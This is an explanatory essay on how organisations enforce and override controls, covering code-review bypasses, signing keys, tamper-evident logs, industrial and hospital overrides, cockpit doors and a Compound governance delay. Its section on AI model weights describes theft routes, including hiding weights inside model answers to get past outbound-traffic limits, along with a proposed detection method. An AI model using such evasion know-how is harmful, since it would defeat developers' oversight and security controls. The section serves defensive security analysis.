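Many companies keep their code on GitHub, a major code-hosting service, and rely on its settings for review and release. A company can require a set number of approvals before GitHub accepts a change to a protected branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* states that, by default, these restrictions don't apply to people with administrator permissions. The company has to turn on a separate setting to include them.

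GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes rules that can hold a release until a reviewer approves it. By default, administrators can bypass these rules and force the release, but a company can disallow this. The company can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one has to approve. That reviewer can be the person who started the release unless the company forbids self-review.

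GitHub (2023) called the administrators' power "break glass" when it introduced it in March 2023. The name suggests emergency use, but customers are responsible for making sure that someone reviews each use. Until that month, according to GitHub's *Info messages for bypassing branch protections in Git* (2023), a person who pushed a change past the branch rules was not told they had done so. GitHub now sends that person a message listing the bypassed rules. This helps administrators who didn't realise they had bypassed them, but it doesn't notify anyone else.

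Even with the bypass turned off, an administrator may still be able to edit the rule itself. SLSA gives the example of an administrator who removes the review requirement, pushes a change and then restores the requirement to hide what happened. A later check of the settings would not reveal the removal.

A company can make a gate harder to skip by setting rules for the whole organisation. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*, only the organisation's owners and people with a particular permission can manage those rules, so an ordinary repository administrator can't change them. GitHub also lets people who manage rules for a whole enterprise disable them temporarily. Setting rules at a higher level reduces the number of people who can change or disable them, but some people still can.

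SLSA makes lapses visible when the people who can still suspend a control do so. When a change enters the protected branch, the hosting system must record at that moment which controls it was enforcing. If somebody suspends the review rule for ten minutes, the company can no longer claim an unbroken history of review and must restart the claim from a later version. A customer who checks the records can see the gap. This still depends on the hosting company, whose staff might have internal tools for altering code or records.

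### Keys that need several people

Everything after the build depends on the signature, so whoever can sign can forge a release. Careful organisations keep the private key in a hardware security module, a device that creates the key internally, signs what it receives and doesn't release the key in readable form. Many of these devices erase their keys if someone opens the case. The owner can also require several people to present smart cards before the device accepts new settings or, for the most valuable keys, signs anything.

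The internet's address system relies on one such key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the devices that hold the key at two sites in the United States. Each site has seven trusted volunteers from around the world, and at least three of them must take part before the staff can use the key. They hold a scripted ceremony a few times a year, which anyone can watch online. In February 2020, The Register reported that ICANN had to postpone a ceremony because it couldn't open one of its safes. The delay was harmless, but a similar one might do harm if a company needed to release an urgent security fix.

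A ceremony is practical for a few signatures a year. A build service may need thousands a day, so companies usually let the service request signatures automatically and require several people only for changes to the device. The key is then safe from theft, but an attacker who takes over the build service can still use the device to sign a malicious program, because the device cannot distinguish it from a legitimate one. The hardware still limits the damage, since the attacker can no longer forge signatures once the company removes them from its systems. An attacker with a copy of the key could go on signing from anywhere until the company replaced the key.

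### Logs that nobody can rewrite

Someone also needs a reliable record of what the company signed and released. Write-once storage such as S3 Object Lock is one way to keep it. Another is to chain the entries, so that each contains a fingerprint of the one before. If an administrator changes entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 51. Correcting entry 51 creates the same mismatch with entry 52, and so on to the end of the record.

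An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint and produce a new chain with no visible fault. Giving outsiders a copy of the latest fingerprint at regular intervals defends against this, because the new chain won't match their copies, which the administrator can't change.

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs, which Google engineers proposed in the early 2010s, for the certificates that prove a website's identity. Each log arranges the certificates' fingerprints in a tree, with each one computed from the two below it. To prove that a certificate is among a million entries, a log has to supply only about 20 fingerprints, because doubling 20 times takes you from one to just over a million. Major browsers reject new public certificates that come without evidence of logging, so the logs are part of a gate as well as a way to detect forgeries afterwards.

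Even write-once logs may need exceptions. A court might order a company to delete personal data from its code history. SLSA permits such deletions only for legal or privacy reasons. It recommends that the system require an administrator and at least one other trusted person for each deletion, and that the organisation record each one. The organisation may keep that record private, so outsiders might never learn of the deletion.

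### A lock inside the weapon

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that interrupts the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. The crew that has the weapon must get the code from a higher command. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. Designers placed the lock deep in the mechanism so that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass it, and would probably ruin the weapon in the attempt.

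The United States developed these locks because of its weapons in Europe. Around 1960, members of Congress visited allied bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, some protected by little more than a single American sentry. In National Security Action Memorandum 160, issued in June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for weapons assigned to NATO. The sentry guarded only one route to the bomb, while the lock applied wherever the bomb went and whoever held it, much as Borg's check applies however a program arrives.

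Many officers worried about the opposite failure, that a weapon would stay locked in a war because the code hadn't arrived. This worry is the background to a well-known claim about Minuteman, the American land-based missile. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros. He said crews had to confirm, as a checklist step, that the dials showed only zeros, and that this lasted until 1977. Blair also said that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had ordered the locks, was furious when Blair told him about the zeros decades later.

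The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, Foreign Policy reported in 2014. Blair was a first-hand witness, but he published his account about thirty years later. The Air Force had the records, but it also had an obvious reason to deny an embarrassing story. The claim remains disputed, though popular articles often present it as settled history.

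If Blair was right, the people in charge of the codes chose one that everybody knew, so nobody had to bypass or break the locks. Even a lock that works perfectly is only as good as the organisation that sets its code, and this organisation had never wanted the lock.

### Safety systems that share nothing with the controls

In chemical plants and refineries, the usual danger is a fault or a mistake. A plant's ordinary control system keeps the process running by opening and closing valves as temperatures and pressures change. Because operators adjust it all the time, many plants have a second system, called a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. This system might have a single job, such as cutting off the supply if the pressure in a tank passes a limit.

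Separating the safety system from the ordinary controls lets operators change those controls as often as they like without touching the safety system. It also keeps the safety system simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly, which was Anderson's third condition. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in process plants, calls for enough independence that the ordinary controls can't compromise the safety function.

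A safety system can give much less protection if it shares a part with the ordinary controls. In an invented example, the ordinary controls fail once every ten years, and the safety system fails on one in a hundred of the occasions when the plant needs it. If the two are independent, the tank bursts about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that both systems read the same pressure sensor, and that a faulty sensor causes one in ten of the control failures. The safety system also fails in those cases, so the yearly chance of a burst becomes 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.011. That is once in 92 years, about eleven times as often as with independent systems.

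Connections between the systems can do the same damage. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. FireEye, the security firm that investigated, reported that they had gained access to a computer engineers used to program the safety system. The controllers had a physical key switch that would probably have prevented reprogramming, but according to later accounts someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, which is how the plant discovered the attack.

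### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them, stored in a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

A check at the point of execution can make sure that a developer's own machines run only approved models, but it can't protect weights that have been stolen. A program stolen from Google's data centre loses its certificate, and with it access to customer data. Stolen weights don't need a certificate, because the file itself is valuable and the thief's machines won't run the developer's check. To prevent theft, the developer has to control who can read the weights and what can leave the building.

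The usual yardstick comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should be able to stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional criminals looking for an easy target
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by leading state hacking groups
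5. top-priority operations by the most capable states

They advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and harden the programs through which people use the weights. They didn't think a developer could reach level 5 at the time.

Google's *Controls*, a guide to securing AI systems, similarly recommends minimising internal access to weights in storage and in use, and protecting models so that anyone can verify that nobody has altered them. The guide states these as one-line goals and gives no numbers.

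Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, activated stricter protections in May 2025. By its own account, it had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The company said the protections mainly targeted attackers without the resources of a state.

The limit on outgoing data slows theft because the weights are so large. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy one terabyte in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than nine days, which gives the security team a good chance to notice. The limit applies no matter whose password the thief has or how many approvals the thief has faked, so it remains useful when several other controls have failed.

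A model has to send out answers, and a thief who controlled the machines could try to hide the weights in them. A popular service that produced a million words or word fragments per second, at four bytes each, would send 32 megabits per second of legitimate traffic, enough to carry a terabyte in about three days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) proposes having a separate system recompute a sample of the answers and flag any that the model was unlikely to have produced. It estimates that this could slow such a thief more than 200-fold. The result is promising, but the checking system would also need protection.

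Daily research is another weak point. Google says that human review before deployment doesn't suit the repeated small changes of machine-learning development. It uses other controls there but doesn't describe them. Researchers may change their code many times a day, and much of that code needs the weights to do anything useful. A gate that works well for a finished product may therefore be weakest where people handle the newest models.

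Confidential computing might let an administrator manage a machine without being able to read the weights on it. A special processor keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area, and it receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software. Borg similarly withholds the certificate until a program passes the check.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. In its ranking of the most important priorities, confidential computing for AI systems came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth, but neither was among the six most cost-effective. These rankings are opinions about what people should build, and the field still has to develop the hardware module. Some of its authors disclose that they work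 for companies selling security services the paper recommends. Two of the paper's authors also helped write the RAND report, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

### Who would have to be compromised

The table uses the engineer's change again and assumes a company with every step in place. An attacker at an earlier step still has to get past the later ones. But someone who can use the emergency flag or controls the checker can skip all the earlier steps.

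| Step | Who would have to be dishonest or compromised | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | The author, or anyone with the author's login | The review |
| Review | The author and one reviewer, or one person with two accounts | More reviewers or more senior ones, though SLSA expects diminishing returns |
| Review rules | An administrator of the repository or the organisation | A record showing that the rule lapsed |
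| Code-hosting service | An employee of the service with internal tools | The service's own two-person approvals and logs |
| Build | An administrator of the build platform | The platform's own controls, or a second independent build |
| Signature | Whoever controls the build service, or enough card-holders to reconfigure the signing device | Hardware that doesn't release the key |
| Log | The log's administrator and everyone who holds an outside copy of its fingerprints | The number and independence of those outsiders |
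| List of acceptable programs | Someone who can edit the policy, and one reviewer | Review of changes to the policy |
| Check at the point of execution | One person allowed to use the emergency flag | A logged justification and alerts to two teams |
| The checker itself | Whoever administers it | At Google, "strict automated requirements and additional manual controls", which Google doesn't describe |

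## How do overrides happen in practice?

Google doesn't publish how often its engineers use the emergency flag, but researchers who measured overrides in factories, hospitals and company accounts found many of them. Some people overrode controls to steal, while many others were trying to finish a job, often with their manager's knowledge.

### Guards on factory machines

Many industrial machines have a guard with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. By the early 2000s, German accident insurers suspected that workers were deliberately disabling these devices, but the insurers' accident statistics had no category for it. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues tried to find out how common this was in metalworking (*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, 2006). They counted anything that made a protective device ineffective, so their figures include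 both overrides and bypasses.

A short survey covered 940 people, about two-thirds of them safety inspectors or company safety specialists and the rest people on training courses. Overall, respondents estimated that tampering had put nearly 37% of protective devices out of action, permanently or temporarily. The company specialists, who know their own factories best, estimated just under a third. Respondents also blamed tampering for nearly a quarter of all accidents at work.

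The 37% figure for protective devices is an informed opinion, because nobody counted disabled devices in the factories. An English press statement from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, applies the figure to machines instead. The two rates can differ. If every machine had four guards and one of them was disabled, 100% of machines would be affected but only 25% of guards.

Apfeld and colleagues also collected 202 detailed cases, which inspectors recorded on routine visits when they noticed tampering or somebody pointed it out. Old equipment didn't explain the tampering, since 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later and about half had a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European safety rules. Those rules already required guards that were hard to defeat. According to DGUV, some suppliers had described how to tamper with their own machines and provided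 the tools.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey, run from 2020 to 2022. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that 27.2% of machines had disabled safeguards, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. More than half thought the problem had declined over the previous decade.

The 37% and 27% figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier survey counted devices in metalworking and the later one counted machines in every industry. In wood and metal firms, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. The later survey also recruited people at trade fairs and through social media, so it may have attracted those who already cared about the subject. Together, the surveys are good evidence that tampering is common, but they can't reliably show whether it is declining.

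Most people who work at these machines know that someone has disabled the safeguards, but few feel in greater danger, according to DGUV (2021). The number of injuries is uncertain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, attributes a figure of about 10,000 a year to the later survey, but DGUV's own account of that survey contains no such count.

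### Saving time, with the manager's knowledge

When Apfeld and colleagues asked an open question about why people tamper with guards, 43% of the answers were about time: faster work (22%), pressure from time or targets (14%) and higher output (7%).

People usually disable a guard to fix or adjust a machine, rather than during normal operation. In the later survey, 63% of respondents said it happened most often when someone was tracing or clearing a fault, 52% mentioned setting up and adjusting the machine, and 51% mentioned repairs. In each case the worker needs to see the machine move, but it can't move while the guard is open.

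Half the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of the tampering, and only 17% could say definitely that this had never happened. DGUV found that respondents whose managers tolerated tampering estimated that 33% of machines had disabled safeguards, compared with 22.9% among other respondents. Tampering had caused an accident according to 36.8% of the first group and 17.9% of the second.

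Managers who tolerate tampering probably encourage it, but the survey can't show how much. An accident investigation may reveal that a manager knew about the disabled guard, which would produce some of the link between tolerance and accidents even if the manager's attitude had no effect. Small firms also reported both more tolerance and more tampering, and they may differ from large ones in other ways, such as having older equipment or fewer safety staff.

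Accountants describe the same pressure at the end of a month or year, when a company closes its books. In Journal of Accountancy's *Lessons in internal control lapses from major fraud cases* (2026), the forensic accountant Tammy Thomas says that staff accept entries that make no sense because they need to finish, and mean to look at them the next week. If somebody skips a reconciliation and nothing happens, skipping it again becomes easier. This is one practitioner's experience, without measurements, but it fits what the factory surveys found.

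### Devices that get in the way

A worker who has to clear a blockage with the guard open needs a safe way to do it, such as a mode in which the machine moves slowly while someone holds down a button, but many machines don't have one. *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, a German commission on safety standards, attributes much of the tampering to machines with no safe mode for set-up, adjustment or fault-finding. A two-year study of computer-controlled machine tools by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory also identified poor design as a major cause, according to the trade article *Report: why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*. Operators often considered the guards impractical.

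How often people disable a safety device seems to depend a good deal on its type. In DGUV's later survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, but only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam. Workers generally find light barriers less of a nuisance.

Poor design also contributed to an explosion at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, on 23 April 2004. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, published its findings in 2007. The factory made PVC in a set of similar-looking reactors. An operator had washed out one of them and went to the floor below to drain it. He apparently turned the wrong way and reached a reactor that was in use, full of hot, highly flammable vinyl chloride under pressure.

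An interlock kept the valve at the bottom of the reactor shut while the reactor was under pressure. But the factory also had an emergency air supply that could open the valve anyway, so that staff could empty a reactor if its pressure was rising out of control. The CSB concluded that the operator had probably used it. Vinyl chloride poured into the building and exploded while workers were trying to stop the release. The explosion killed five of them and seriously injured three.

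The operator was among the dead, so investigators had to infer his reasoning. He probably thought he was at the clean, empty reactor and that its valve had jammed. If he had been right, overriding the interlock would have done no harm. No display on that floor showed the state of each reactor, so the stuck valve was the best evidence that he was at the wrong one, but he seems to have taken it for a fault.

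The interlock worked as designed, but operators could override it with the emergency air supply, and only a written procedure restricted that supply's use. The CSB criticised Formosa for relying on a procedure to prevent a catastrophe. A physical lock with an unlocked override gives about as much protection as the rule about when to use the override. Formosa had also had a warning the year before, when an operator at its Louisiana plant opened the valve on the wrong reactor.

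### Exceptions that become routine

Hospitals often limit each employee to the records of certain patients, but they also provide break-glass access, because a doctor treating an unconscious stranger can't wait for permission.

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined how staff at hospitals in central Norway used an exception to override access controls. In one month, about 43% of some 12,000 users opened records this way, about 295,000 times in total and for roughly half the patients. Many of the recorded reasons were stock phrases or uninformative, and the researchers concluded that nobody could realistically search the log for misuse. At one minute per entry, checking a month's log would take about 30 people working full-time.

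Røstad and Edsberg thought that Norwegian hospital staff needed the exception to treat their patients because the ordinary permissions didn't match the work. But anyone who was snooping was well hidden among 295,000 legitimate entries. Break-glass access protects privacy only if its use is rare enough for someone to notice.

A fatal drug error at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville in December 2017 involved an override. Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was waiting for a scan, and a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, tried to get it from an automated dispensing cabinet, which normally releases a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the prescription. She typed the first two letters of "Versed", but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When she couldn't find it, she used the cabinet's override, took out vecuronium by mistake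 and gave it to Murphey. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and Murphey died the next day.

In 2018, federal inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services found that the hospital had failed to keep its patients safe. Vaught had also missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and a judge sentenced her to probation.

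Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses used the override every day. By her account, the hospital had instructed them to use it to get round delays while it replaced its records system, and Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 overrides in three days. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, also describes frequent non-urgent overrides at other hospitals. It attributes them to queues at the cabinet, insufficient training and confusion about when staff may override.

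If Vaught's figure is right, nurses treating this one patient had used the override about seven times a day without disaster. When nurses use an override to get bags of fluid as well as emergency drugs, it doesn't prompt them to stop and think. It also bypasses the pharmacist, who might have caught the mistake.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design didn't allow for any such damage. Engineers studied each case, judged the risk acceptable, and used that flight as a baseline for judging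 the next one.

NASA had a release gate for the space shuttle. In 1985, a manager placed a formal constraint on launches because of problems with the booster seals, then waived it for flight after flight. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers objected, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers.

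Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures rather than cynically breaking rules they knew to be important. Each waiver had paperwork and an argument behind it. Her explanation is persuasive, but it is much easier to apply after a disaster, because organisations also tolerate many small departures that never cause one and get little attention. A long series of waivers is a good reason to re-examine the rule and the practice, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

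### Why doctors dismiss drug alerts

Prescribing software in many hospitals displays an alert when a doctor orders a drug that could react badly with another one the patient takes. The doctor can usually dismiss the alert and continue. Published override rates range from 55% to 98%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of how clinicians respond to such alerts and linked the frequent overrides to alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many warnings.

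*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that health workers generally favour these alerts. It attributes the high override rates to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases.

Suppose doctors enter 20,000 orders and one in 200 is dangerous. The software flags 95% of the dangerous orders, but also 10% of the safe ones.

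| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe orders | 1,990 | 17,910 | 19,900 |
| Total | 2,085 | 17,915 | 20,000 |

Of the 2,085 alerts, 1,990 are false, which is about 95%. The software makes far more mistakes about safe orders because there are so many of them. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread will be right about 19 times out of 20. The chance of seeing 20 false alerts in a row is about 39%, which means many doctors will go through long runs without a useful alert.

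Dismissing alerts isn't necessarily a good policy just because it is right 95% of the time. If checking an alert takes one minute, the doctors would spend about 35 hours checking all 2,085 and find 95 dangerous orders, or one for every 22 minutes of work. A hospital would probably consider that well worth the time. But each check takes time from a doctor with a queue of patients, and the benefit is rare and goes to someone else.

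The habit then removes most of the software's benefit. The software detects 95 of the 100 dangerous orders, but if doctors dismiss true and false alerts alike 90% of the time, the hospital stops fewer than 10.

Real figures can be close to these invented ones. Pharmaceutical Press, a publisher for pharmacists, cites a study of an emergency department in which 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) over ten months were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and the researchers considered most of these overrides appropriate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the next stage, in which clinicians override alerts automatically and miss the true ones as well.

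Some alerts also go wrong for non-medical reasons. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives several examples from hospital software. One alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of old diagnoses in the patient's record, such as depression, instead of the reason for the current admission. Another, about checking a new patient's medicines, fired whenever a doctor started the process before the pharmacist had finished. People who dismissed these alerts were correcting the software's mistakes.

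*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of the evidence, treats alert fatigue as a fault of the whole system and not just of individual clinicians. This seems right for most overrides, because telling doctors to pay more attention doesn't reduce the 1,990 false alarms.

### When the person overriding is a thief

Fraud is different because the person overriding the control knows the action is wrong. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about people who steal from their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

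Investigators in the survey named the main weakness that had allowed each fraud. It was a lack of controls in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. Because investigators could name only one weakness per case, the 19% excludes cases where an override played a smaller part.

Overrides accounted for about a fifth of the frauds at every rank, although auditors worry especially about overrides by senior managers, who can instruct other people to ignore a rule. The big difference between ranks was the amount of money lost.

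| | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 |
| One perpetrator | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two perpetrators | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more perpetrators | 31% | $324,000 |

These losses cover all the frauds, not only those that involved an override. Executives handle larger sums, so they would probably steal more even if everyone faced equally strong controls. Their frauds also went undetected for longer, with a median of 23 months compared with 8 for ordinary employees. Among owners and executives, 12% received no punishment from their organisation, compared with 2% of employees.

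Three or more perpetrators took part in 31% of these cases, which is a concern for multi-party approval. However, the 31% is not a failure rate for approval schemes, because the accomplices were often suppliers or customers, who cannot approve anything inside the firm.

ACFE's method also skews the results. It asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. That leaves out most small frauds, so the typical fraud probably costs much less than the table suggests. It may also inflate the share of cases with several perpetrators, if larger frauds tend to need more people. ACFE required a complete investigation and a reasonably certain culprit, and could use only 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. The survey also misses frauds that nobody discovered, which likely include those by skilled executives who override the controls and hide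 the evidence.

### What reduces overrides

The drug-alert calculation suggests starting by reducing false alarms or limiting which patients the alerts cover. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would leave 199 false alarms beside the 95 true ones, so nearly a third of alerts would be true. Restricting alerts to a group of patients in whom one order in 20 is dangerous would have about the same effect, even with the original software. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would still leave about 95% of alerts false.

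Hospitals can also reserve the strongest controls for the worst dangers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Reminders stopped 517 of 52,146 questionable prescriptions, or about 1%. Warnings stopped 54% of 68,341, and mandatory alerts stopped 97% of 3,427. Mandatory alerts made up less than 3% of all alerts, so they didn't interrupt people constantly.

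The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the levels covered different kinds of prescription. The study recommends reserving the mandatory level for drugs that a patient definitely shouldn't have, and doctors may accept those corrections more readily anyway. But the reminders were so ineffective that the hospital seems to have gained little from showing more than 50,000 of them.

In factories, the best-supported remedy is to give workers a safe way to watch the machine and clear faults, which removes the reason for tampering. Both the German and the British research identified poor design as a cause, and people tamper less with devices that don't obstruct them. But none of these studies followed factories before and after a redesign, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

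When DGUV asked its respondents what would help, 72% chose "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part, and 67% chose a clear commitment from management. These are opinions, but the evidence for management commitment is a little stronger because firms whose managers didn't tolerate tampering also reported less of it.

For dispensing cabinets, the research review suggests ensuring that doctors write prescriptions promptly, so that nurses need to override less often. It also mentions a proposal to make nurses state the medical reason for each override. A hospital could then identify and fix the problems that led to overrides. Røstad and Edsberg wanted Norwegian hospitals to use their access logs in the same way. An override log is useful even when it reveals no misuse, because it shows where the ordinary rules don't fit the work.

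Two measures against fraud stand out in ACFE's data. Organisations that monitored their transactions for suspicious patterns had median losses 53% lower than those that didn't, and organisations that carried out surprise audits had losses 50% lower. Fewer than half of the victims had either measure in place. Well-run organisations may be more likely to adopt these measures, so the measures may not account for the whole difference. But both are plausible defences against overrides in particular, because they check what happened to the money and don't rely on the approval that someone has overridden.

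The most obvious remedy is to remove the override. The hospital with three levels of alert came close to this, since very few prescriptions got past a mandatory alert. But every blocked prescription counts as a success in its interception figures, which don't measure how many of those patients needed the drug.

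## When does a control that nobody on the spot can override do harm?

A control that nobody on the spot can override does harm when it blocks the right action. Such cases are hard to count because the organisation usually sees only that the control worked. Two became public because the losses were large. In one, 150 people died, and in the other, a lending service paid out more than $100 million in error.

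### The cockpit door

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, published its findings in its *Final Report* (2016).

The cockpit door was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. International rules called for a door that could withstand gunfire, grenade fragments and attempts to force it. The designers also provided a way in if the pilot collapses. A crew member outside can type an ordinary code, which sounds a one-second buzzer, and the pilot then opens the door with a switch. If nobody responds, the crew member can type an emergency code. The buzzer sounds for 15 seconds, and then the door unlocks for five seconds.

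The pilot can block the emergency code by moving the switch to LOCK, which is useful if a hijacker has forced a flight attendant to reveal the code. This disables the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot can renew the lock as often as necessary.

The captain left the cockpit shortly after 9:30 UTC. About half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. Four minutes after the captain left, someone outside sounded the buzzer. The crew called on the interphone, knocked, and finally struck the door violently. Air traffic controllers in Marseille called eleven times. The co-pilot did not answer any of them, and at 9:41 the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. BEA concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately. He had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, which he had hidden from his employer.

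The cockpit recording from the descent contains one short buzz and no emergency alarm, so either nobody entered the emergency code or the co-pilot had already disabled the keypad. Investigators couldn't distinguish the sound of the keypad switch from the other noises. It made little difference which happened, because the co-pilot could have vetoed the code anyway.

The door worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that an attacker would be outside. They gave the final decision to whoever was in the cockpit, and that day the person in the cockpit was the one the crew needed to stop. In a similar case 16 months earlier, a captain alone in the cockpit of a Mozambican airliner selected a descent to the ground while somebody knocked on the door. That crash killed 33 people.

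BEA considered three other designs: a fingerprint reader for the crew, a key that a pilot takes when leaving, and a reinforced door placed further back so that the lavatory is on the pilots' side. It thought each would either weaken security or add cost for little benefit. It noted that attacks by outsiders were considered the greater danger, so it didn't recommend changing the door. It gave no figures for that comparison.

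### A second person in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued a temporary recommendation, *SIB 2015-04* (2015), that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant usually comes in and can open the door if something goes wrong.

BEA thought that another person's presence might also deter a suicidal pilot. But it pointed out that pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them, and that the rule let an additional person into the cockpit, which could create a new security risk. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also objected, complaining in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the measure was not based on a thorough assessment of threats and risks.

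In July 2016, EASA changed its advice and let each airline assess the risk and decide. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule after concluding that it didn't make flights safer. The aviation site 50skyshades reported that SWISS, another airline in the group, was abolishing it too.

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board when the captain went to the lavatory. The co-pilot had a seizure 36 seconds after the door closed. According to the Spanish Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission's *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), he involuntarily moved several switches and pressed hard on a rudder pedal. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course, but no pilot supervised it for about ten minutes.

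When the captain came back, he tried the ordinary code up to five times. Almost two and a half minutes passed before he used the emergency code. The co-pilot, pale and sweating, then opened the door by hand before the timer ran out. The captain took over and landed safely in Madrid.

The two flights show that the emergency code works when a pilot is too ill to respond, but not when a pilot wants to keep the door shut. The Spanish investigators pointed out that even when the pilot was ill, a second person in the cockpit could have noticed the seizure and opened the door at once. They asked EASA to look at the question again.

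EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (May 2026) restored two authorised people in the cockpit as the preferred approach. EASA said that experience in countries such as the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that had kept the rule, showed no new risks that outweighed the danger of a locked-out pilot. The second person should operate the door and know how to raise the alarm, but stay out of the pilots' seats. The recommendation isn't binding, and a national authority may accept a different arrangement that the airline shows to be equally safe.

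EASA had recommended the rule, made it optional and recommended it again within about 11 years, without much data on how many accidents it prevents. One study that the Spanish investigators cite estimated that a group of 10,000 pilots would have about one seizure every four years, and most of those wouldn't happen while a pilot was alone in the cockpit. Deliberate crashes are even rarer, so an airline can't learn much from a few years without one.

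### A repair that had to wait a week

Compound is a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrencies. It runs as a set of programs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, and rewards its users with a token called COMP. Compound Labs, the company that developed it, handed its main decision-making role to people who hold COMP. They vote on changes to the programs, and each approved change takes effect only after a compulsory delay called a timelock. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, the delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code.

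Proposal 62 changed how Compound divided rewards between lenders and borrowers. It took effect on 29 September 2021, after 729,781 votes in favour and none against, according to Compound's newsletter. An error in the new code let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned.

Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" to turn off the payments, NewsBTC reported. Any repair had to go through the normal process for changes, which took at least seven days.

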